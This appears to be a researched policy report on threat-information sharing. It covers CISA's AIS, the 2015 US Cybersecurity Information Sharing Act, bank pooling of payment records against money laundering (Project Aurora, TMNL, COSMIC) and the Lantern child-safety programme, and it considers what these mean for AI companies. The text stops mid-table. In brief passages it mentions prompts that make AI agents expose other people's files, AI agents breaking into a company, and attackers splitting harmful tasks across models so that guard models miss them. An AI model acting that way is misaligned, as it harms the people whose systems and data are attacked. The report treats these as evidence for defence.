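The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs AIS as a free service. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, describes how AIS works. Suppose a hospital employee receives an email with a link to a fake login page.

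1. The hospital describes the fake page's address and the sender's email address in STIX, a standard language for threat information that other organisations' software can read.
2. It removes the employee's name and any patient details, which would not help anyone recognise the attack. It can keep the sender's address, even if that identifies a person, because the address is part of the threat.
3. Its software sends the entry to CISA using TAXII, a standard method for exchanging such files.
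4. An automated check looks for personal information, and staff review anything it finds.
5. CISA hides the hospital's identity and adds a score giving its own opinion of the indicator.
6. The entry goes into one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is for all participants, and one is for organisations outside the federal government that have signed a further agreement.
7. A bank that receives the entry can block the page and search its own records for earlier visits to it.

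Hiding the hospital's identity protects its reputation, but it also makes it hard for the bank to ask what happened next.

CISA passes entries on in real time, but only after somebody has found the attack and described it. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines reviews from seven departments and agencies. It records a complaint from the Treasury's security centre that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. That is too late to stop attackers who move between networks within minutes.

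### The 2014 antitrust statement

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another, because they could use the information to fix prices or divide up customers. Some companies feared that sharing threat information would break this law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce it, said in a joint statement that they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

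The Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* explains that threat information is usually technical and differs greatly from prices, output or business plans. When the two agencies assess an exchange, they ask whether it makes firms more able or willing to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. The Justice Department had reviewed a similar plan in 2000, a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange details of attacks as they happened. The department did not object, provided that the exchange covered only physical and computer security and that nobody discussed prices, purchasing or future products.

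The statement explained how the two agencies interpreted existing law but did not change the law. It also addressed only the companies' antitrust worries. *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (Braverman, 2014) pointed out that the statement did not reduce their liability under privacy laws.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by creating a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields people from liability when they share information under set conditions. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" for a cybersecurity purpose despite any other law.

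Besides addresses and file fingerprints, the Act's term includes weaknesses in software, ways of defeating a security control, tricks that get a user to let an attacker in, and descriptions of stolen data. But the information must be necessary to describe or identify something of this kind, so a company could not use the Act to share all its network logs in case they proved useful.

The definition of a cybersecurity threat also limits what companies can share. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only breach consumer terms of service.

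The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* and the neighbouring sections set out what companies gain and where the protection stops.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over monitoring or sharing done under the Act | Companies that share with the federal government must generally use the DHS process |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and help one another against threats | They may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans, or organise a boycott |
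| Public disclosure | The government must withhold shared indicators from freedom-of-information requests | Government agencies may still use them for the purposes the Act lists |
| Regulation | Governments may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities | Indicators may inform new rules on cybersecurity |

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that does not directly relate to the threat. It can have someone review the indicator or use a program that removes such details. The Act does not require anyone to share indicators or act on those they receive.

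These protections have not removed companies' fear of antitrust law. According to an Intelligence Community OIG report covering 2023 and 2024, the Justice Department told its inspector general that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust issues. Some also thought that cooperating with law enforcement could lead to trouble with regulators. The antitrust exemption was at least seven years old by then, so passing such a law may not be enough to persuade cautious companies to share.

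### Privacy objections and the record since

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the Act before it passed. They objected that it overrode existing privacy laws, defined threats too loosely and let companies share personal details that they had failed to recognise as personal.

They also objected to what the government could do with the information. The U.S. Code requires DHS to automatically pass indicators to the other agencies named in the Act, including the Defense Department. Agencies may use the indicators against hacking, but also to prevent a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage or the theft of trade secrets. Information that a company shared to stop hacking could help convict someone of a different crime.

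Supporters replied that sharing was voluntary, that the Act covered only threat information, and that both companies and agencies had to remove unrelated personal details. The available evidence mostly supports them. Officials at all seven agencies said that in 2023 and 2024 they had received no notices of failures to remove such details and knew of no harm to anyone's privacy. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case that had used information shared under the Act as evidence.

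However, this evidence comes largely from the agencies themselves. The Justice Department does not track how often it uses shared indicators in prosecutions, and a person whose details passed through the system would probably never find out. The record also provides little evidence about the risks of sharing AI conversations. A hospital can usually remove a patient's name from a report about a fake login page without making the report less useful. In a conversation with an AI model, however, the personal parts may be the evidence of what the user intended.

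### Fewer participants and one large contributor

The inspector general's reports give the number of participants in AIS and the number of indicators they shared. The indicator totals include defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
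| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep them. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* quotes the report's findings that CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and that one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA had also planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS but never opened it. But participation had already halved in 2021, so the May 2022 decision cannot explain most of the loss.

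In 2022 the number of indicators fell by 92%, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834 in a year. Participation fell by only 10% in 2022, whereas in 2021 it had halved and the number of indicators had fallen by only 18%.

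The recovery in 2024 also came from a single contributor. According to DHS OIG, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Each share comes to about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests that the platform's indicators went into both collections and that the total of 10.3 million includes most of them twice. Without this contributor, the total would have been about 1.5 million, still more than in 2023 but far from a tenfold increase.

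### Free-riding and low-value indicators

A shared indicator mainly benefits other organisations, because the one that shares it already knows about the attack. Suppose a company spends $500 on staff and legal advice to prepare an indicator, and each of the 104 other participants gains $20 from it on average. The others gain $2,080 in total, but the company gains nothing directly. It would save money by free-riding, which means using everyone else's indicators and contributing none of its own. If every participant did this, no indicators would be shared.

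An exchange could discourage free-riding by sending indicators only to those who contribute, but the Act gives federal agencies no power to do this. A private centre such as FS-ISAC can set its own conditions and charge members who only receive.

The figures for AIS are consistent with free-riding but do not prove it. The platform that joined in 2024 passes on data from its many customers, so it would probably contribute far more than an ordinary company even if everyone shared all they had. CISA officials told the inspector general that some federal agencies were reluctant to spend resources on preparing information for outsiders, which fits free-riding. Others said they had nothing new to offer. An earlier report by DHS OIG (2020) linked the poor quality of shared information partly to how few participants contributed.

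A large number of indicators can also be a nuisance. Participants told CISA that the volume was less of a problem than being unable to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry. Some security devices can store only a limited number of indicators, so their owners have to choose which ones to load. The Commerce Department found that many indicators from AIS lacked the context needed to tell whether they still applied, and the Energy Department reported fatigue among its industry partners. The Justice Department received 123,172 indicators through AIS in 2024, down from 184,310 in 2023, even though the exchange's reported total had risen almost tenfold.

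CISA's opinion scores are meant to help recipients filter out weak indicators. Grouping recipients by industry might help more, as it did in the network studies, but AIS has no collections for single industries. In May 2024 the Treasury started a separate feed of indicators chosen for financial institutions.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in both years, CISA spent about $11 per indicator in 2023 and $1.20 in 2024. The cost per indicator fell because of the volume one contributor shared, so the fall is not evidence that the indicators were more useful. Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached for the 2025 report gave feedback. All ten were private organisations that found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

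The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a more favourable view. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the Act has helped the government and private organisations to share threat information, and that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to do so. That may be true of sharing with the government, but FS-ISAC had already been running for 16 years when the Act passed. The official figures count indicators and participants rather than attacks prevented, so it is hard to say how much protection either system has provided.

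### Short extensions since 2025

The Act's protections were due to expire on 30 September 2025, and they lapsed when much of the federal government shut down the next day. In November, Congress restored them until 30 January 2026. After a second, much shorter lapse, it extended them to 30 September 2026.

A temporary funding measure kept the protections in force that autumn by moving the expiry date to 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December the House published a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

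The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the Act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul insists on adding a provision about speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) reports that they have cited threats from AI as a reason for urgency.

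Companies can still share threat information during a lapse, and whatever they shared beforehand stays protected. The 2014 antitrust statement does not depend on the Act. But companies can no longer count on courts to dismiss lawsuits over information they share during the lapse. In 2025 CISA said it had no immediate plans to close AIS if the Act expired, though its officials expected the number of indicators to fall.

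Companies also lost a protected place to talk in March 2025, when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Its successor is ANCHOR-CI. CIPAC had let companies discuss security with federal officials without the public-meeting rules that normally apply to government advisory groups. These discussions can supply context that an indicator lacks, such as how an attack began or which defences failed, but companies are less likely to describe their own weaknesses if the public might hear about them.

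### Whether the Act covers records of AI misuse

Congress wrote the Act to protect computer systems, but much AI misuse harms people without attacking a system. The table shows how the Act's definitions apply to several kinds of evidence that an AI company might hold.

| Evidence | Covered by the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and files from a user who is breaking into other organisations | Probably | They describe an attack on information systems |
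| Use of a stolen API key | Probably | It involves unauthorised access to a system |
| A server name or credentials left behind by AI agents that broke into a company | Probably | The definition does not require a human attacker |
| A prompt that makes an AI agent reveal another person's files | Probably | It defeats a control that protects information |
| A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | The model's refusal protects the public rather than a computer system |
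| Accounts that write propaganda | Probably not | They may break the terms of service without attacking any system |

On this reading, the Act would have covered much of the evidence from the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 and from the attack on Mexican government agencies. It would also have covered the details that OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged in July 2026. It would help companies much less in comparing evidence of influence operations or of users seeking help with biological weapons.

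The antitrust exemption could also limit what AI companies share. They could probably exchange the network addresses and account names of known hackers, but comparing all their accounts to find people who used several services might count as exchanging customer lists, which the exemption does not allow. A planned centre for AI companies, modelled on the ISACs, would have the same problem if it relied on the Act.

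The Act is least suited to patterns spread across organisations. A request that looks harmless on its own may count as a threat indicator once someone has seen the rest of the attack, but a company has to decide whether it may share the request before anyone has put the parts together.

The U.S. Code might offer a way around this, because it lets a private organisation monitor another's information system for a cybersecurity purpose with that organisation's written consent. Several AI companies could therefore authorise one outside body to search the records on all their systems for signs of hacking. The Act's definition of monitoring includes acquiring and possessing information as well as scanning it, so the body might be able to examine unflagged conversations. But it could do so only to protect information systems. The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so an AI company that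 had promised a customer not to store its conversations, or not to show them to outsiders, would still be bound by that promise.

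## Banks that searched their payment records together

In 2020 five Dutch banks set up an outside body to look for money laundering in their combined payment records, including the records of customers nobody suspected. Launderers move the proceeds of crime around until the money seems legitimate. They often spread it over several banks so that each bank sees only a small part of the scheme, much as an attacker can split a task between several companies' AI models.

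Banks' existing methods of detecting money laundering are expensive and catch little of it. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, estimates that criminals launder $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year and that authorities seize about 1% of it. Financial institutions spend about $274 billion on compliance, more than five times the highest estimate of what authorities seize.

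### How money passes through three banks

Suppose a criminal has €18,000 in account 1 at Bank A, obtained through fraud. The money passes through four accounts that belong to money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts for a fee. Each mule keeps €300, and the rest ends up in account 6.

| From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1 (Bank A) | Account 2 (Bank B) | €9,000 |
| Account 1 (Bank A) | Account 3 (Bank C) | €9,000 |
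| Account 2 (Bank B) | Account 4 (Bank C) | €8,700 |
| Account 3 (Bank C) | Account 5 (Bank B) | €8,700 |
| Account 4 (Bank C) | Account 6 (Bank A) | €8,400 |
| Account 5 (Bank B) | Account 6 (Bank A) | €8,400 |

A bank records every payment its customers send or receive, so each of these banks sees four of the six payments. Bank A sees account 1 pay two people and account 6 receive money from two others, but nothing in its records connects accounts 1 and 6. Banks B and C each see two customers who receive a payment and send on slightly less. Honest customers do this too, for example when they collect money for a shared purchase.

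If the banks combine their records, an analyst can follow all the money from account 1 to account 6, except the mules' €1,200. The records are easy to link because each payment record lists the accounts at both ends. For example, the analyst can match the €9,000 that Bank A recorded as sent to account 2 with the €9,000 that Bank B recorded as received there.

### Project Aurora's invented payments

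BIS's Project Aurora measured how much this wider view would help. Real payment records are hard to obtain, so the researchers generated synthetic records that imitate them. The data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 financial institutions. Each record gave the sender, the recipient, the amount, the time, the payment method, and the countries and institutions involved.

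The researchers modelled ordinary behaviour on real domestic payments and then planted laundering schemes in the data. In most schemes, money spread out from one account through several layers of accounts and came together again at the end, with mules taking a small fee at each layer. Other schemes used smurfing, which keeps each payment below the amount a bank has to report. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

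The researchers then searched the data at three levels: one institution's records, one country's records, and all six countries' records. They compared the kind of fixed rules that banks commonly use with four machine-learning methods. The most successful was a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and uses an account's connections to assess whether it is suspicious.

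### Searching records without revealing them

Banks could not hand over such records unprotected, so the researchers also tested ways to hide them. They first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted. The encrypted payments were too large to process, even on a group of computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The researchers therefore encrypted only the customers' identities and added random noise to the figures describing each customer's behaviour. A central server could still recognise when two encrypted identities belonged to the same customer. It ran the search and returned the results, and each bank decrypted the identities of its own customers.

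They also tried federated learning, in which organisations train one detection program together without exchanging their records.

1. A central server sends every bank the same program.
2. Each bank trains the program on its own records. This changes the program's weights, the numbers that determine its verdicts.
3. The bank sends the changed weights to the server and keeps its records.
4. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to banks with more data, and sends out the new version for another round.

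Suppose a bank with 3 million payments changes one weight to 0.6, and a bank with 1 million changes it to 0.2. The server would set that weight to (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.5.

Federated learning helps a bank spot mules because the shared program has learned from mule accounts that other banks caught. But the bank applies the program only to its own payments, so in the example above, Bank A might become more suspicious of account 1 but could not tell that the money had come back to account 6. The method is also not perfectly private, since someone might be able to reconstruct some of the original data from the weights.

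### What pooling added

The table shows the best result that BIS reports for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Launderers found (recall) | Cut in false positives, compared with fixed rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | up to 25% | – |
| Each bank alone, machine learning | over 50% | about 40% |
| All countries' records pooled | about 80% | over 75% |
| All countries' records pooled, masked | about 75% | about 80% |
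| Each country's records pooled, masked | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Masked national pools, with federated learning between countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| Federated learning only | just under 70% | about 40% |

According to BIS's *Project Aurora* web page, the project detected up to three times as much laundering, with up to 80% fewer false positives. Both figures compare machine learning on pooled records with fixed rules at single banks, so they combine the effects of a better method and more data. A bank could more than double its recall, to just over 50%, by adopting machine learning without sharing records. Pooling then raised recall to about 80%.

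Pooling did more to reduce false alarms. For every 100 false positives that the fixed rules produced at single banks, machine learning produced about 60 at single banks and about 25 on a country's pooled records. Federated learning alone produced about 60, no better than machine learning at single banks. BIS also reports federated learning's recall inconsistently, as just below 70% in one place and as twice that of the fixed rules, or about 50%, in another.

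Two of the simpler machine-learning methods gained little from using the banks' pooled records. BIS attributes this mainly to the researchers' decision not to tune each method, but it also notes that graph neural networks are naturally better at using connections between accounts. Banks that pool their records but keep a method that assesses each account separately might therefore gain little.

### What synthetic data cannot prove

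The comparison between the three views is probably more reliable than the recall figures, because every method searched the same data. But the benefit of pooling still depends on how many of the planted schemes crossed between banks and countries, which the researchers chose. Their choice may be realistic, since BIS cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, as saying that almost all large schemes cross borders.

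In other ways, the test was easier than real detection. Every record was complete and in the same format, and the researchers knew who all the launderers were. A real bank can train its program only on the launderers it has caught, who may differ from those it missed. The planted schemes also formed the kind of network that a graph neural network is good at finding, and they did not change during the test. Real criminals who knew that banks were pooling their records could hold the money for longer than 14 days, or move part of it in cash.

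BIS reports the drop in false positives as a percentage but does not say how many innocent customers each method flagged, so a bank cannot use the results to work out what share of its flags would be correct.

BIS calls for tests on real payments, and in July 2025 it announced a second phase of the project that is meant to include them. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* describes a more realistic synthetic dataset that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helped to make from real bank records, but its laundering scenarios are still synthetic.

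### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

The five Dutch banks did use real payments. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. Of these, TMNL monitored only businesses' payments.

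TMNL is an example of record pooling with masked identities. The banks sent it details such as the time, destination and value of each payment. They first replaced company names, account numbers and business registration numbers with codes that meant nothing without the bank's encryption key. This is called pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, because whoever has the key can still identify the customer.

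Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) explains that the banks did not show their records to one another. When TMNL found a suspicious pattern, it told the banks whose customers were involved. Each bank then examined its own customer and decided whether to report the matter to the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives such reports.

When TMNL began, Ropes & Gray considered it unclear how much detail the banks would receive. In the three-bank example, if TMNL tells Bank B only that account 2 looks suspicious, Bank B still sees only ordinary payments and has little to investigate. Describing the whole ring would give Bank B information about other banks' customers.

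Little public evidence shows how well TMNL worked. *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime* (2022), from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), summarises a survey of 15 sharing platforms. It reports that TMNL contributed to time savings of 85% in "financial intelligence tasks". That figure does not show how many criminals TMNL caught or how many honest firms it flagged. Siegers's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* describes TMNL's work as finding unusual patterns that no single bank could see, but Siegers was TMNL's chief executive.

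### Privacy objections and the end of the Dutch pool

In October 2022 the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that would have given joint monitoring an explicit legal basis and extended it to private individuals. It covered all the banks' customers, excluding only individuals' payments under €100.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already criticised an earlier draft of the bill. It warned of "unprecedented mass surveillance" and called the plan a banking dragnet, according to Security Management's *Conceptwetsvoorstel aanpak witwassen komt neer op bancair sleepnet*. It objected to a central database in which algorithms would search the payments of every account holder in the country. The government revised the bill, but in January 2023 the authority told parliament that its main objections still stood. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house,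 said in a debate that the Council of State, which advises on new laws, had recommended dropping joint monitoring.

A payment record can reveal a lot about a person even if it doesn't describe what they bought. The finance minister acknowledged in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024) that a membership fee or donation can show a customer's religion or politics.

Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet* reports that the chairman of the banks' association replied that payments which look normal at one bank may point to laundering when combined with the same customer's payments at other banks. The chairman also argued that joint monitoring was the only way to find such patterns. The three-bank example supports the first claim. Project Aurora gives some support to the second, although in its test machine learning at single banks still found about half of the launderers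 without pooling. The Dutch central bank, DNB, also supported TMNL, but wanted good privacy safeguards.

EU negotiations settled the dispute before the Dutch parliament did. Member states had wanted each country to decide whether to allow joint monitoring. The European Parliament insisted on one rule for everyone, and the European Commission feared that financial firms would move to the country with the loosest rules. According to the minister, the Netherlands was the only country that expressly wanted to keep the national option. The final regulation restricts pooling mainly to higher-risk customers. It applies directly in every member state, as DNB's *European AML/CFT framework* explains, so a Dutch law could not restore the wider pool.

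In April 2024 the minister said that TMNL could continue if it met the new requirements. In July the banks decided that its existing model could not meet them and began to wind down its operations, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (The Paypers, 2024) reports that TMNL planned to design a new model for the regulation, which takes effect in mid-2027.

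TMNL therefore ended because the law limited whose records it could use. The banks had already solved the technical problem and managed to cooperate despite being competitors. They stopped three years before the regulation was due to take effect, probably because they saw little point in investing further in a system they would have to replace.

### How EU law limits what banks can pool

Four principles of EU data protection law shaped this dispute. An organisation needs a legal basis, a ground recognised by law, to use personal data. Purpose limitation means that it should not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. For example, a bank that pooled payments to find launderers could not use the pool to choose whom to offer a loan. Minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. Proportionality means that the benefit must justify the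 intrusion.

The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC) reports that the EU's general privacy law does not on its face prevent banks from sharing information with each other. More commonly, banks hesitate because no law specifically permits it. Article 75 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation does. *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, by the Dutch finance ministry, compares Article 75 with the Dutch bill.

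| Subject | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any firm in the EU with anti-laundering duties, in any sector |
| Whose payments | All customers', except individuals' payments under €100 | Those of higher-risk customers, and of customers whose risk the firm needs more information to judge |
| Other data | None | Customer details, company owners and, with the FIU's permission, suspicious transactions |
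| Check before starting | None, but independent audits later | Supervisors check the safeguards, with the privacy authority where necessary |
| Use of results | Each bank must make its own decision | Each firm must make its own decision and not rely on the shared information alone |
| Official review | Within five years | After eight years |

The regulation addresses minimisation mainly by limiting which customers' records a firm can share. It addresses purpose limitation by prohibiting participants from passing the information on, with a few exceptions. For proportionality, it requires an assessment of the effect on privacy and forbids using algorithms without human involvement.

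In some respects the regulation allows more than the Dutch bill did. Firms can share across borders and between industries, and they can exchange suspicions as well as payments. But the regulation excludes most of the ordinary-looking records that a pool needs to find a distributed pattern. Suppose each of the six accounts in the example has a 30% chance of a higher-risk rating, independently of the others, and a payment enters the pool if the account at either end has that rating. The pool would then contain all six payments in the ring only about 7% of the time. It would often contain some of them, which might be enough to start an investigation.

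Supporters of wider pooling also need evidence that is hard to collect without it. Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports that the Dutch data protection authority considers the new European measures justified only if they can be shown to work. Banks can show this only by testing on real payments, and the law already limits which payments they can use.

### Sharing that starts with a suspicion

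Singapore's system, COSMIC, also requires a sign of risk before banks can share a customer's information. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* reports that the customer's profile or behaviour must show certain "red flags". The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed COSMIC with six large banks and launched it in April 2024. It covers the abuse of shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that help the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

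COSMIC had a firmer legal basis than TMNL because parliament passed a law for it before it opened. Sharing was voluntary in the first phase, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, and the law includes safeguards for legitimate customers.

MAS considers the early results encouraging. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that COSMIC has helped banks find suspicious networks, send more reports to the authorities and close many questionable accounts. MAS plans to add more banks and more kinds of crime over the next two years. However, these results come from the regulator that helped build the system, and the number of reports is a poor measure of success. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites research suggesting that many low-quality reports probably mean firms are reporting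 to satisfy the rules.

The United States has allowed a similar exchange for much longer. Since 2002, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has given financial institutions a safe harbour when they share information about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. Taking part is voluntary, and institutions must first register with the Treasury's financial crime office. Datos Insights' *Breaking Down Barriers* reports that the industry still finds it hard to share important information after more than two decades.

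Such systems can still uncover much of a network once someone has found one member of it. If Bank B suspects account 2, it can warn Bank C, which can look more closely at account 4 and see the payment to account 6. GCFFC describes US investigations in which banks worked together on cases law enforcement had already opened. On average, the banks identified five times as many people and companies possibly connected to a case as investigators had known about. Some of them may have been innocent, and the figure does not show how many cases the banks could have found without an initial lead.

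FATF (2026) counted at least 84 partnerships between authorities and private firms worldwide. More than 75% of the countries that reported to it use partnerships to share general information, such as warning signs, and 55% to 66% use them to share details of cases or customers. In South Africa, banks' analysis of suspicious activity led to the break-up of a pyramid scheme and the freezing of 60 accounts that held over $450,000.

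### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank may close the account of a customer it suspects. BIS notes that fear of penalties encourages banks to do this to reduce their own risk, a practice known as de-risking. A member of the Dutch parliament asked about de-risking in April 2024, after a news report that small firms were losing their accounts because of strict anti-laundering rules. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk* (2024) records the questions and the minister's answers.

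Sharing suspicions can make such mistakes much more harmful. Suppose each bank wrongly closes the accounts of 1 in 1,000 honest firms. If two banks decide independently, a firm that uses both has a one-in-a-million chance of losing both accounts. If the banks share their suspicions, and the second follows the first in 20% of cases, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times as high, even though neither bank has become less accurate.

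GCFFC reported in 2022 that Singapore was creating a shared database of customers whom banks had dropped because of financial crime. A database like this could spread one bank's mistake to all the others. The customer may also be unable to correct the mistake, because anti-money-laundering laws usually forbid banks from revealing that they have reported someone.

The EU's rule that a firm must not rely on shared information alone should prevent some of these closures. But a bank that has received a warning may judge its own records less fairly, and treat an unusual payment it would otherwise have ignored as the second piece of evidence it needs to close the account.

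### How AI conversations differ from payments

Two banks both record a payment between them, but when an attacker copies text from one company's AI model into another's, neither company has a record of the transfer. The attacker can also reword the text on the way, whereas a launderer cannot change the number of the receiving account.

Banks also have to check their customers' identities, monitor payments and report suspicious ones. AI companies often have little more than a user's email address, phone number and payment card. A customer who opens accounts with two AI companies under different names is therefore harder to recognise than one who does the same at two banks.

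Masking also works better for payments than for AI conversations. TMNL could replace a company's name with a code and still trace its payments. In an AI conversation, private details may appear in any sentence, so they are harder to find and replace. In many countries, companies must also obey separate laws on reading people's messages.

TMNL started with business customers, whose payments are usually less private than those of individuals. Starting with businesses might be wrong for AI companies, because some of their business customers have zero-retention agreements.

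Limiting the pool to suspicious customers, as the EU and Singapore do, would also cause AI companies to miss more than banks do. A mule's account can look slightly odd to its own bank, but the guard models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* flagged almost none of the parts of harmful tasks. Federated learning would be easier to adopt, because developers could train a shared misuse detector without exchanging conversations. It might help each developer recognise kinds of attack that the others had already seen but, as with the banks, it would not identify which conversations belonged to the same attack.

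## Child-safety signals shared between online platforms

When an adult who wants to exploit a child meets the child on one online platform and continues on another, the platforms have no common record, unlike two banks that handle the same payment. In *Announcing Lantern*, Litton explains that the adult usually poses as a friend or someone the child's own age on a public forum, then directs the child to private chats and other platforms. The forum may have a record of only friendly talk. The chat service may have the threats or demands, unless encryption stops it from reading them, and a payment company may have a record of a few small transfers.

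Litton heads the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that fights online child sexual abuse. The coalition announced Lantern in November 2023, after a two-year pilot. Through this programme, companies warn one another about offenders and abuse material.

### How a signal reaches another company

Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Of these, 28 were technology companies, such as Meta, Discord and Roblox, and three were financial institutions.

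Lantern is a form of indicator sharing whose members call the indicators signals. A signal can be a web address, a keyword, a prompt for an AI model, a hash that identifies a file, or information about an account. *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the consultancy BSR wrote for the coalition before the launch, lists names, dates of birth, gender and contact details among the account information that members may share.

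A signal passes from one company to another as follows.

1. A company finds child sexual abuse on its own platform, and a member of staff confirms the finding.
2. The company acts against the account or material under its own rules.
3. It uploads details that could help others to ThreatExchange, a sharing system that Meta developed. It must attach at least one tag from an agreed list, such as the tag for grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them.
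4. Another company looks for the same details on its own platform and investigates any match.
5. If it finds a breach of its own rules, it acts, and it can report the result to Lantern.

The uploading company may share a signal only if the law and its published privacy policy allow it, and only if sharing is necessary and proportionate to the suspected abuse.

The platform that receives a signal has to make its own finding because the signal includes little of the evidence behind it. Two people may use the same account name on different platforms, and a keyword that offenders use on one platform may be ordinary slang on another. The companies' rules also differ. Lantern therefore has no function for automatically closing an account when a signal matches.

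### An investigation that reached three companies

One of the coalition's cases began when police asked Meta for information about a man who was making and sharing abuse images of a child. Meta investigated and found attempts to arrange meetings with children in return for money, goods or services. It reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, and shared signals through Lantern.

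Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

The Tech Coalition says Block would have struggled to recognise these payments without the signals and background from Meta. This is plausible, because a payment record shows who paid whom and how much, but seldom why. Meta had evidence of what the payments were for, and Block had evidence of who else was involved. The investigation started with a suspect the police already knew about, so it shows how sharing can widen an existing case, not how it can uncover a new one.

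In another case, the first lead came from Twitch, which shared signals about activity it had already reported to NCMEC. Meta used them to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. He also seemed to have an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl. British police arrested him, and he lost his job coaching children's football. The coalition chose these cases for its own report, so they show what Lantern can do but not how often it gets such results.

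### What the figures for 2025 count

| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 | Removed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
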